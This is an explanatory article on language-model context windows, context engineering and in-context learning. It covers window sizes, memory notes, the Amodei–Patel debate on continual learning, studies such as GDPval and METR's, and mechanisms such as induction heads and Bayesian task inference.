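# Context as a lever on language models: what a prompt can and cannot supply

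## What is a context window?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its context window is the most text it can take into account at once, including what people and other programs supply and what the model has written so far. *Context windows*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, compares the window to a working memory, as distinct from the much larger body of text used to train the model.

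Many people who build or use language models believe that the surest way to get useful work from one is to put the right information into the model's context window. Choosing, ordering and maintaining that information is called context engineering. To see why it might matter so much, it helps to know where else a model could get information.

### Tokens, weights and training

Developers measure context windows in tokens. A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one, that a model reads or writes as a single unit. Punctuation and spaces count toward the total too. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens before it reaches the model.

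Mathematically, a language model is a conditional probability distribution, $p(x_n \mid x_1, \dots, x_{n-1})$. It assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given all the tokens so far. *Out of One, Many* (2022) gives the example of "Can you come", after which a model might give "home" a high probability and "bananas" a low one. If "come" is replaced with "eat", the ranking reverses. To produce a whole answer, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the result.

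The probabilities depend on the text and on the model's weights, which are numbers inside the model. Training sets their values. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the developer runs the model over an enormous collection of text and adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. A model fresh from this stage will continue any text, and may well continue a question with more questions. Post-training then shapes how the model responds to people. At the start-up Mirendil (2026), one researcher working with AI agents pre-trained a coding model, Mirendil-Base, in three and a half months, and the company then post-trained it into a model named Fern.

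After that the weights normally stay fixed, and nothing a user types changes them. So a deployed model has two sources of information about a particular situation, its weights and its context. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a lesson for general users, calls the weights parametric memory. The context is everything in the window when the model answers: instructions, documents, examples, conversation and the results of any tools.

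A model's weights hold information only up to a certain date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives April 30, 2026 as that model's knowledge cutoff, so its weights hold no record of events in November 2026. The cutoff can be imprecise. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was trained on data up to January 2026, but Anthropic considers its knowledge reliable only through August 2025. The weights also lack most of what was never public, such as a contract on somebody's laptop. They may hold a great deal about contracts in general, which helps the model interpret this one, but its clauses have to be in the context.

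### One request, followed through the window

The message a user types is often the smallest part of the context. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* simulates a session in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools and can gather some of its own context. In the simulation, a user asks the agent in one sentence to fix a login bug. The token counts are illustrative, but they give a fair idea of the proportions.

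| What enters the window | Tokens |
|:--|--:|
| System prompt | 4,200 |
| Saved notes, project conventions, lists of available tools | 3,650 |
| The user's message | 45 |
| Four program files that the agent opens | 6,900 |
| Results of a search through the code | 600 |
| Project rules and formatting reports that load automatically | 890 |
| The model's analysis and its edits | 1,800 |
| Output of the test run | 1,200 |
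| Closing reply | 400 |

The system prompt comes first. It holds the developer's standing instructions on behaviour, tools and format, and the user normally doesn't see it. Notes and project files load next, before the user has typed anything. The user then sends a message, and the model first responds with a request to open a file. The surrounding software opens the file and adds its contents to the window. This is a simple case of retrieval, which means searching a collection for passages and adding them to the context. The collection might be the staff handbook for an office assistant, or the whole web for a chat app.

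The model then runs again on the longer text. It generates a request for another file, then one for a search, then its edits and a request to run the tests. All 1,200 tokens of test output go into the window, like everything else, although the user sees on screen only that the tests passed. By the final reply, the window holds about 19,700 tokens, and the user wrote roughly one in 440 of them.

Those 45 tokens were not enough on their own, because they do not include the faulty code. Researchers call context sufficient when it contains enough information to determine the answer, and here that took several files. A chatbot without tools would have had to guess or abstain, either by asking for the code or by declining to answer. If the user had typed only "fix the login page", the request would have been underspecified, because it leaves out information needed to determine the right answer,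 and reading more files might not have supplied it.

The model retains nothing between runs, so the software resubmits the whole conversation, including the model's replies, with each new message. Long conversations therefore fill the window much faster than the user's typing would suggest. Any reasoning the model writes before its answer also takes up space, as do images and tool descriptions. On Anthropic's service, an input that is too long for the window returns an error. If the input fits but the reply reaches the limit, the reply stops there.

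To save space in its context window, the main agent in the same simulation hands a research task to a second agent with a separate window. The second agent reads 6,100 tokens of files and sends back a 420-token summary, and only the summary takes up space in the main agent's window.

### What happens when the session ends

A conversation does not change a model's weights, so information that was only in the context window is unavailable in the next session unless software saves it and loads it again.

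Anthropic's lesson illustrates the usual remedy. On Tuesday a user mentions a preference, and Claude writes it in a note. When the user opens a new conversation on Thursday, the app inserts the note before the first message. This looks like remembering, but the model is the same and just has one more line in its context. It has no access to anything from Tuesday that isn't in the note. Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its saved notes, whichever comes first.

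Long sessions lose information in a similar way before they end. When a window is nearly full, many apps use compaction, in which the model writes a summary that replaces the conversation. In the Claude Code simulation, the summary takes up 12 percent of the space of the exchanges it replaces. It keeps the user's requests, key snippets of code, and a record of errors and their fixes, but omits the full tool outputs and the intermediate reasoning. The agent therefore no longer has the exact text of the files it read and must reopen them if it needs a particular line.

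Notes and summaries carry information forward without changing a model's weights. It is a separate question whether they can replace continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after deployment.

### Putting examples in the prompt

The idea that supplied text could take the place of training became prominent with GPT-3. Until then the common way to get a language model to do a particular job was fine-tuning, a further round of training that typically needed thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples and changed the weights. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, left the weights alone and described the job in the prompt, the text that the model receives as input. A prompt of the kind they used looks like this:

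```
Translate English to French.
bread => pain
winter => hiver
cheese =>
```

The most likely continuation is "fromage". This is few-shot prompting because the prompt contains a few worked examples. Prompting with one example is called one-shot, and prompting with only the instruction is called zero-shot. Brown and colleagues used the term in-context learning for a change in a model's behaviour that comes from material in its context while its weights stay the same. They left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from its training.

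Examples improved GPT-3's scores by amounts that varied with the task. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it answered 64.3 percent correctly with only an instruction, 68.0 percent with one example and 71.2 percent with as many as would fit. The last score was higher than any earlier fine-tuned model had achieved when it also had to answer without looking anything up. On CoQA, which tests conversational question answering, the score rose only from 81.5 to 85.0. Larger models generally gained more from examples than smaller ones. On some tests of reading comprehension and logical inference, GPT-3 did poorly even with examples.

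The size of the context window limited how many examples a prompt could include. GPT-3's window held 2,048 tokens, enough for 10 to 100 examples in most tasks. Window size remained a constraint for some years. *Using Large Language Models for the Interpretation of Building Regulations* (2024) describes an attempt to have GPT-3.5 turn building codes into formal rules. Because the rules were long and the window held 4,096 tokens, only about 30 examples fit.

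### From 2,048 tokens to a million

Windows were small because these models process text with an operation called attention, which relates the tokens in the window to one another. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains that the computation attention requires grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the text quadruples the computation. A window of a million tokens is about 490 times the size of GPT-3's, and comparing every pair of tokens in it would take roughly 240,000 times as many comparisons.

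Context windows grew slowly at first. Steven Johnson, who worked on NotebookLM, Google's tool for questioning one's own documents, recalled that about 1,500 words fitted when the project began in the summer of 2022 (quoted in Willison, 2024). By November 2024 the figure was 1.5 million words. The windows of OpenAI's general-purpose models grew in smaller steps, from 4,096 tokens for GPT-3.5 to 8,192 or 32,768 for GPT-4, depending on the version. Anthropic's *Models overview* of September 2025 listed 200,000 tokens for both Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, with a million available for Sonnet 4 as a test feature. GPT-5 could handle 400,000 tokens, of which 128,000 were for output.

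Context windows of a million tokens became common in 2026. Anthropic made them generally available for two models in March, and by April AI Central's *The million token models* listed leading models from five families with windows of that size. On developers' own pages from later in the year, Anthropic lists one million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5, and OpenAI lists 1,050,000 for GPT-6 Astra, with at most 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) lists up to a million for that model, and AI Toolbox, an independent site, lists 1,048,576 for the newer Gemini 4 Carbon. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max also has a million-token window, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-Max preview with a million-token context window* (2026).

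An app may offer a smaller context window than the model supports. According to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, Claude Opus 4.8 has a window of one million tokens in Claude Code and 500,000 in the ordinary chat app.

A few companies have announced much larger windows. On December 2, 2026, the research company Subquadratic released SubQ Savant, which has a window of 4 million tokens. *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) attributes this to sparse attention, in which the model attends only to the positions it selects as relevant, so computation grows in proportion to the length of the context rather than its square. The company says this reduces the computation in each attention layer 575-fold at the full 4 million tokens. Mirendil's Fern, released in October 2026, holds up to 10 million tokens, which the company says is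 enough for days of an agent's work.

A window of ten million tokens was not new by then. The start-up Refiant had launched a model with one in July, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Refiant goes where rivals only promised with a 10 million-token AI model* (2026), and Meta had claimed the same size for Llama 4 Scout before that. The Decoder's *LTM-2-mini sets new record for AI context processing* covers the company Magic's 2024 announcement of a model for computer code with a window of 100 million tokens. These figures measure how much text fits in the window, not how well a model uses it.

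How much text fits in a million tokens depends partly on the tokenizer. The May 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Models overview* equates a million tokens with about 750,000 words for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only 555,000 for Claude Opus 4.7, whose newer tokenizer cuts text into smaller pieces. Two models with the same advertised window can therefore differ by about a quarter in how much English text they hold. At 300 words to a printed page, a million tokens is 1,850 to 2,500 pages. The software developer Alderson assumes larger pages, of 500 to 1,000 tokens each, and estimates 1,000 to 2,000 pages. Anthropic's lesson equates a million tokens with three copies of *Moby-Dick*.

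An adult who reads 240 words a minute would need between 39 and 52 hours to read it all. GPT-3's window held about 1,500 words, which the same reader would finish in six minutes.

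## Why might enough context be the key to harder problems?

*Model intelligence is no longer the constraint for automation*, an essay written soon after GPT-5 came out in 2025, gives the example of an employee who asks a language model for the slides for next week's board meeting. Good slides depend on the company's strategy, how long its cash will last, which risks worry the directors and what they said at the last meeting. None of this is in the model's weights, and a more intelligent model would lack it too. Many people who work with language models reason from cases like this, but some draw much stronger claims from them than others.

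### Three claims

Let $P(m, c)$ be the probability that model $m$ does a task well when its context is $c$. The weakest claim is that context is necessary. For many tasks, $P(m, c)$ is low for every $m$ if $c$ lacks certain information. Hardly anyone disputes this, and the board slides show why.

A stronger claim is that context is now the main bottleneck, meaning that most useful work would gain more from better context than from a better model. In symbols, $P(m, c^{+}) > P(m^{+}, c)$, where $c^{+}$ and $m^{+}$ are realistic improvements to the context and the model. The essay argues for this, and OpenAI has said something similar about its business customers.

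The strongest claim is that, with the right context $c$, a current or nearly current model could do even the jobs that people take months to learn. A context that includes the finished slides would trivially suffice, so the claim is interesting only if a person or the model can assemble the context without already having done the task. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, holds a hedged version of this claim.

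Jessy Lin of the company Engram said on Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* that models' usefulness now depends less on raw intelligence than on understanding new contexts. Lin wants to train that understanding into the weights, so a person can see context as the bottleneck without favoring longer prompts.

### Context engineering

In January 2023, Riley Goodside, an early specialist in prompting, divided prompt engineering into "context engineering", which is selecting and preparing relevant material, and "prompt programming", which is writing clear instructions. The term "context engineering" caught on only in June 2025. Willison, who collected these early uses, quotes Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, who preferred it to "prompt engineering" and defined it as supplying all the context that makes a task "plausibly solvable". Lütke is claiming only that context is necessary,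 since a model can still fail at a solvable task.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, endorsed the term "context engineering" because people associate prompts with short descriptions of a task. Simon Willison thought the name would last because most people took "prompt engineering" to be a pretentious term for typing into a chatbot. The engineer Liz Fong-Jones later compared a model to a junior developer who has read every textbook, has never worked on your code, and remembers only the last hour of instructions. In this comparison, sticky notes on the developer's desk help, but they stop helping once there are a hundred of them.

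Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* similarly advises developers to find the smallest set of tokens that makes the desired result likely, because models recall material less accurately as the context grows. It recommends a few varied examples over a long list of special cases, and tools whose purposes don't overlap. An agent can keep file paths and links in its context and open the files only when it needs them.

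Anthropic also expects more capable models to need less preparation by people. InfoQ's *Context Language Models* (October 2026) described models from researchers at Meta, MIT and the University of Washington that manage and edit their own context. The researchers reported substantial gains in performance and computational efficiency. If better models are also better at choosing their own context, then $c$ depends partly on $m$, and it is harder to tell which of the two is the bottleneck.

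### Is intelligence still the limit?

The 2025 essay divides a task into a specification of what the user wants, the local knowledge needed to do it, and a solver, which is a model with tools. When the specification is incomplete, the model has to infer the rest from its general knowledge and context.

Mathematics often has no such gap. One problem at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2,025-by-2,025 grid so that exactly one square in each row and each column stays uncovered. The statement contains everything needed for a solution. Models from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal standard on the contest as a whole but failed this problem, so the limit there was the models' ability. By contrast, *Model intelligence is no longer the constraint for automation* argues that a model ten times smarter, given the same limited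 context, would make the board slides a bit better, but not great.

In February 2026 OpenAI launched Frontier, a product for running agents inside companies, with a similar diagnosis. It said the way its customers built and ran their agents was slowing them down, and that the problem "isn't model intelligence". According to Axios' *OpenAI launches platform to manage AI agents* (2026), Frontier connects agents to a company's databases, customer records and support tickets, gives each agent an identity and permissions, and includes ways to learn from feedback. OpenAI's diagnosis therefore covers more than missing context, and the company had a commercial interest in making it.

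The thought experiment about the smarter model holds the context fixed, but an agent doesn't have to accept the context it starts with. A more capable one might look up the minutes of the last meeting, or ask which risks the directors care about. A reader made a related objection in the comments under the essay. People also get vague and incomplete instructions, and use their intelligence to fill in what is missing. If a model can't do that even after several rounds of feedback, the reader argued, its intelligence is still part of the problem.

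A study by Damon McMillan, which Willison summarised in February 2026, gives some evidence on the relative size of the two effects. McMillan ran 9,649 experiments in which 11 models wrote database queries, using descriptions of databases in four formats and at sizes from 10 to 10,000 tables. The choice of model mattered most. The TOON format makes files about 25 percent smaller, but with the largest database, Claude models used 740 percent more tokens with it than with the common format YAML. The models hadn't learned TOON's syntax and searched the files badly, so a gap in their weights made the context harder to use. McMillan varied how the information was arranged and delivered, so the study doesn't measure how much a model loses when the information is absent.

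### Two tests of what context is worth

OpenAI's study *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing that. Its 1,320 tasks were based on the real work of professionals in 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and journalists. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals compared unlabeled work from the models and a human expert.

In a side experiment, they cut the prompts to 42 percent of their original length on average, removing directions such as where to find particular data in the attached files, how to approach the problem, and how to format the result. Expert graders found that GPT-5 did worse with the short prompts and struggled to work out the missing context.

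The experiment shows that directions help, at least for GPT-5. It is weaker evidence that facts help, because the short prompts mainly left out guidance on using material that the model could still open. Patwardhan and colleagues collected new work only from GPT-5, so nobody knows how much worse a professional would have done with the same short prompts.

The main results of GDPval bear on the stronger claims because its prompts supplied the full context of each task, and graders rated 89 percent of them as well specified. With that context held constant, the win rate against human experts rose from 12.5 percent for GPT-4o to 39.0 percent for GPT-5, so better models helped a great deal even when the context was good. Good context was also not enough for the models of 2025. The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert on 47.6 percent of tasks, and it lost most often because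 it had not followed instructions it had been given.

One result does support working on context. Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 a general checklist, which included converting its finished files to images and inspecting them. The checklist contained no facts about any particular task, and it raised the win rate by 5 percentage points.

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, compared people who knew a project's code with people who didn't. It took recent issues from one of its own code repositories and timed the staff who maintained the code as they worked on them. It then gave issues to outside contractors who had relevant professional experience but had never worked on the project. The maintainers scored each result as they would a colleague's work: 1 if they could accept it as it was, 0.75 if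 it had small flaws, and 0.25 if it needed changes before they could accept it.

| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Contractor's score | Ratio of times |
|:--|--:|--:|--:|--:|
| 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 1 | 16 |
| 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 0.25 | 6 |
| 9, second part | 5 min | 69 min (slight variant) | 1 | 14 |
| 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 0.75 | 19 |

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, all models from 2024, also attempted the issues. The contractors' times predicted the models' success fairly well, but the maintainers' times did not. Issue 11, the simplest for the maintainers, required short comments in ten files, and no model completed it in about 30 runs. The models knew the project's tools and methods, which the contractors often didn't, but seemed to have trouble with the wider context of a real codebase.

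These differences are very large for people with similar jobs, which makes it plausible that background knowledge helps a lot. But there are only four timed comparisons, and the maintainers may also have been more skilled at this sort of work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* includes no test of contractors or models given the maintainers' background knowledge, so it can't show how much of the gap that knowledge would close. The models already had access to the code, so either they lacked something that wasn't in it, or they failed to find or use something that was.

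### The argument between Amodei and Patel

In the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed Amodei on how an AI could learn a job. A central point was whether access to the code is enough. Patel said his video editors learn, over about six months, what his audience likes, what he likes, and how to trade one off against the other. He asked when an AI would be able to learn the same skill on the job.

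Amodei expects this from what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning AI systems with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners. Such a system would watch the earlier interviews, read the audience's reactions, go through the edit history, and ask Patel and his staff questions. He thought the main obstacle was that models could not yet operate a computer reliably. Scores on OSWorld, a test of computer use, had risen from about 15 percent to between 65 and 70 percent in 15 months.

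Patel replied that he sees the same limit in tasks that need no computer use. When he asks a model to pick the best clips from a transcript, it does perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job, and he can't keep helping it improve as he would an employee.

Amodei then said that users of coding agents rarely complain that the model hasn't spent a year at the company. Patel thought this was because a codebase is a written memory outside the worker's head, which few other jobs have. Amodei took that as support for his position, because if reading the codebase gives the model everything a new employee would take six months to learn, the model has done that learning in its context.

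Both of them may be right about code. Amodei's reply shows that reading can replace months on the job when the job's knowledge is written down. It doesn't show how much of a video editor's knowledge is written down, and even the longest context window can't include information that nobody recorded. Coding agents may also succeed because programs are easy to check, which helps in both training and use. Earlier in the interview, Amodei said he was most confident about tasks that can be verified. If easy checking explains most of the progress, coding is weak evidence about the value of a written memory.

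Patel also doubted that the agents were as productive as their users believed. He cited a 2025 METR study in which experienced developers, working on code they knew well, felt faster with AI but were about 20 percent slower. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a reanalysis of the study's 246 issues and 16 developers, found the data consistent with AI having helped on anywhere from 2.6 to 82.1 percent of the issues. In METR's follow-up from late 2025, the nine developers who returned took 18 or 25 percent less time with AI, depending on the method of calculation, though METR warned that selection may have affected the result. Amodei said that the benefit inside Anthropic was unambiguous and put the overall speed-up from coding models at 15 to 20 percent, up from perhaps 5 percent six months earlier. None of these figures separates the effect of context from that of the model.

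Amodei's main claim was that training and in-context learning "may just be enough" for the country of geniuses. He didn't know for sure, but he thought they would at least go a large part of the way. Training, he said, gives models much broader knowledge than any person has. In-context learning adds something like human learning on the job, "but a little weaker and a little short term", and a million tokens can amount to days of human learning. He also said that Anthropic was working on continual learning, with a good chance of success within a year or two.

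To the extent that more context was needed, Amodei saw no barrier to making windows longer. Patel objected that people report worse results when the window is very full. Amodei called this an engineering problem. A model trained on short texts may well do worse when users give it long ones, and the remedy is to train it on long texts. Long windows are also difficult to serve, because the software stores results for every token in the window (the KV cache), which takes up memory on the chips.

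Amodei's own engineers are less optimistic. They write in Anthropic's guidance that irrelevant material is likely to remain a problem in windows of every size for the foreseeable future, so waiting for larger windows is unlikely to solve it. This doesn't contradict Amodei outright, since a long window can be useful and still work better with less in it.

Patel pressed Amodei on when Patel would have no preference between a human editor and an AI, if each had worked with him for six months. Amodei's hunch was one to three years, at roughly even odds, and he was at least 95 percent confident that it would happen within ten.

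### How much experience fits in a window

Whether six months of experience fits depends almost entirely on how someone records it. Suppose a day's work comes to 30,000 tokens of text. A window of 15 million tokens then holds 500 days, which is ample time to get good at most jobs. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, made a very different estimate for an agent that records its work as screenshots. At 250 tokens an image and two images a second, the record grows by 500 tokens a second:

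$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{250 \times 2} = 2{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 33 \text{ minutes.}$$

The screenshots use 30,000 tokens a minute, as many as the text record uses in a day. A window of 15 million tokens would hold 500 days of text or a little over eight hours of screenshots. Most screenshots would be nearly identical to the one before, because a screen changes little in half a second. The text record is small because it contains only what someone has already judged worth writing down.

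Epoch AI also made a text-only estimate, which is higher because it counts thought as well as reading. It assumes a worker reads 30,000 tokens a day and thinks for six hours at the speed of speech, which adds 60,000. Epoch rounds the total up to 100,000. The table applies all three rates to eight-hour days and counts six months as 125 working days.

| Record | Tokens a day | Time in 1 million tokens | Tokens for six months |
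|:--|--:|--:|--:|
| Selected text | 30,000 | 33 days | 3.75 million |
| Reading and thoughts | 100,000 | 10 days | 12.5 million |
| Two screenshots a second | 14.4 million | 33 minutes | 1.8 billion |

Amodei's "days of human learning" is therefore about right for text, and a million tokens falls well short of Patel's six months at any of these rates. Mirendil's Fern, with a 10-million-token window, could hold more than six months of selected text, or 100 working days of reading and thoughts. No announced window comes near 1.8 billion tokens. That matters for a video editor because much of the work is visual, and a written account of a cut may leave out why it works.

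Epoch AI, writing when Gemini 2.5 Pro was current, reported that context windows were growing thirtyfold a year, but the leading general-purpose models still had windows of about a million tokens in late 2026. Cost is one likely reason. According to Epoch AI, Google DeepMind decided against releasing a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a 10-million-token window because it was too expensive. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists a price of $10 per million input tokens, or $1 per million for text the service has already stored. The whole context is sent again with every message, so a record of 12.5 million tokens would cost $12.50 per reply even at the lower rate, if a window that long existed at those prices.

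### Notes in place of new weights

The claim that long context can replace continual learning assumes that a model can fit six months of notes in its window and act on them roughly as well as a person with six months of experience. Neither Amodei nor Patel cited an experiment that compares such a model with such a person. CL-bench, a benchmark of learning from supplied material, tests part of this assumption.

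Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* traces the dispute to June 2025, when Patel wrote that the lack of continual learning was a "huge huge problem" that would take more than a few years to solve. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, later agreed. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) added that AI companies pay for training environments that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel, which would be strange if models were about to learn such things on the job. Amodei answered in the interview that Anthropic trains on these tasks for variety, not for the particular skills, because varied training generalises, as it did when GPT-2 moved from a narrow set of texts to a broad sample of the web.

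Some critics doubt that fixed weights can ever be enough. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed argue in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* that the world is far more complex than any agent, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations. *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* argues, more technically, that a model with fixed weights can't learn by imitation to reproduce what a learner becomes after changing its weights over millions of steps. One reply to the post points out that a language model does more than run its network once. It can write itself a note, such as where to look first when a certain kind of bug comes up, and read it the next time.

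*When Memories Get Good* predicts that such notes, together with better use of long windows, will serve as a practical form of continual learning in 2026 and 2027. The post also reports that earlier models brought up saved notes where they were irrelevant, and that Kimi K2.5 still did. Epoch AI reports a similar problem within long conversations, where a model can focus so much on its earlier mistakes that users start a new chat. An employee who has learned from a mistake usually doesn't need to reread notes about it before every task.

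Notes also lose detail, and tacit knowledge is especially hard to put into words. Epoch AI accepts this objection but suggests two ways around it. A model could use idle time to work through its recent experience and write a much better record. Alternatively, the software could store the experience as a trained KV cache, which can hold more than a written summary. The weights would stay fixed, but training would have produced part of the context, making it hard to separate learning in context from learning through training.

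## How does a prompt change what a model does?

A prompt leaves a model's weights unchanged, so it can affect the output only by changing what the model computes with them. Researchers understand parts of this computation well, mostly in small models, but still disagree about how to describe the rest.

### Attention

The model first turns each token into a list of numbers. Attention then moves information between tokens, using several units called heads in each layer of the model. For every token, a head computes three shorter lists, called the query, the key and the value. Roughly, the query encodes what information would be useful at this point in the text, the key encodes what kind of information a token holds, and the value is the information itself. The head compares the current token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far, converts the results into weights that add up to one,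 and uses them to take a weighted average of the values.

Suppose the text so far is "Maria put the violin in the case because it". When the model processes "it", an attention head might take 80 percent of its mix from "violin" and 5 percent from "case". The numbers for "it" then carry information about violins, which makes the model more likely to continue with "was fragile".

In symbols, let $q$ be the current token's query, and let $k_i$ and $v_i$ be the key and value of token $i$. The head's output is

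$$\sum_i a_i v_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{e^{\,q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_j e^{\,q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}.$$

Here $a_i$ is the share that token $i$ receives, and $d$ is the length of each query. The softmax function turns the matches into shares. *The Bayesian Reflex* (2026) likens attention to a kernel smoother, a statistical method that predicts an unknown value by averaging known ones, giving the most weight to the most similar cases.

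Training fixes how an attention head computes queries, keys and values, but how strongly the head links one token to another depends on the text. The same weights can therefore link "it" to a violin in one prompt and to a lawsuit in another.

### Copying a pattern from the prompt

The best-understood use of attention in in-context learning is the induction head, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied at Anthropic. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head makes "sat" more likely to come next. This takes two heads in different layers:

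1. The first head copies into each token some information about the token before it. The numbers for "sat" now record that "cat" came just before.
2. At the second "cat", the induction head searches for a token that followed "cat" earlier. It finds "sat" and raises the probability of "sat" as the next token.

The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. After "fig 82 moth grey fig", the same two heads make "82" more likely as the next token. Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by testing heads on repeated sequences of random tokens.

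A model can't complete a translation prompt that ends with "cheese" by exact copying, because the French word isn't in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues suggest that attention heads similar to those that copy exactly can also match patterns loosely. If "bread" was followed by its French translation earlier in the prompt, the model should also translate "cheese". The researchers propose that such heads might account for most in-context learning, which they measure by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th.

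In 34 models tracked through training, induction heads formed early, at the same point that in-context learning sharply improved. Switching the heads off in small models greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning was only correlational.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a later experiment on somewhat larger models, using artificial sequences. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance, and a model with 3 billion weights did much worse but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. This is good evidence that induction heads are necessary for picking up a repeating sequence, but following an instruction may need more. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in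 *From Copying to Composition*, separated copying a nearby example from combining information across the whole prompt, and concluded that in-context learning doesn't develop as a single, uniform ability.

### Inferring which task is meant

Induction heads are a mechanism by which a model can use examples. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) asked what a model achieves when it uses them. To predict text well, a model has to infer what kind of document the text comes from. In a short biography, a nationality often follows a name. Given "Albert Einstein was German. Mahatma Gandhi was Indian. Marie Curie was", a model can infer the pattern of name then nationality and continue with "Polish".

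On this account, the model's prediction is an average over the tasks that the prompt might be an instance of. Write $\theta$ for a task. If the possible tasks form a list, then

$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\theta} p(\text{output} \mid \theta, \text{prompt})\; p(\theta \mid \text{prompt}).$$

The second factor, $p(\theta \mid \text{prompt})$, is proportional to $p(\text{prompt} \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)$ by Bayes' rule. The prior, $p(\theta)$, is how probable the task was before the model read the prompt, and it comes from training.

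Suppose a prompt contains film reviews with labels, and only two tasks are possible. In the normal task, good reviews are "positive" and bad ones "negative"; the reversed task swaps the labels. The model's prior odds are 9 to 1 for the normal task. Under either task, a label fits the rule 95 percent of the time, so an example with a reversed label is 0.95/0.05 = 19 times more likely under the reversed task. After one such example, the odds for the reversed task are 19 to 9, a probability of about 68 percent. After two, they are 361 to 9, or about 98 percent.

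| Reversed examples | Odds, reversed to normal | Probability of the reversed task | Chance of labelling a new good review "negative" |
|--:|--:|--:|--:|
| 0 | 1 : 9 | 10% | 14% |
| 1 | 19 : 9 | 68% | 66% |
| 2 | 361 : 9 | 98% | 93% |
| 3 | 6,859 : 9 | 99.9% | 95% |

Two examples are enough to reverse the model's answers without changing its weights. Even if the odds against the reversed task had been a million to one, five examples would have raised its probability to 71 percent.

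No number of examples can select a task to which the model gives a prior probability of exactly zero. Suppose the right label depends on whether the review has an even number of words, and the model gives this task zero prior probability. After $n$ examples, each 19 times more likely under that task, its weight is still $19^n \times 0 = 0$.

Xie and colleagues trained small models on artificial documents generated from five hidden patterns. Accuracy rose as they added examples to prompts based on those patterns, but in-context learning failed when the prompts were based on five new ones.

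Real training data contain vastly more patterns, and a model may be able to combine familiar parts into an unfamiliar task. Xie and colleagues suggest that copying and reordering could be such parts. So the zero-prior argument implies a limit, but we can't tell from it where that limit lies for a large model. Experiments with whole manuals and invented rule systems are a better guide.

### Do the labels in the examples matter?

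If examples mainly help the model identify the task, correct labels might not matter much. Min, Lyu and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), using 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets and six language models, the largest of them GPT-3. They put 16 examples in each prompt and replaced the correct labels with random ones. Accuracy usually fell by no more than 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. The models still did better than with no examples.

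Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated sentences lowered the scores of several of the models by 3 to 16 points. Using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model had to generate the label. With examples that listed only inputs or only labels, the models did about as poorly as with no examples, or worse. So the models did use the examples, but mostly as a guide to what the inputs looked like, which labels were available and how to format an answer.

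The worked example above shows how this could happen. If half of 16 random labels are right and half wrong, the evidence cancels out, and the odds stay at 9 to 1 for the normal task. Another result is harder to explain with this account: the models still mostly did better with every label wrong than with no examples. On the numbers above, 16 reversed examples would overcome odds of a billion billion to one against the reversed task. Either these models gave reversed tasks practically no prior probability, or they made little use of the pairing between inputs and labels.

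Stronger models can follow the examples in a prompt even when their labels are wrong. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) reversed the labels in the examples but scored answers against the correct ones, so a model that followed the examples perfectly would score zero. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 90.3 percent with normal examples and 22.5 percent with fully reversed ones, while small models hardly changed their answers. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion weights, fell only to about the level of guessing, so size was not the only factor.

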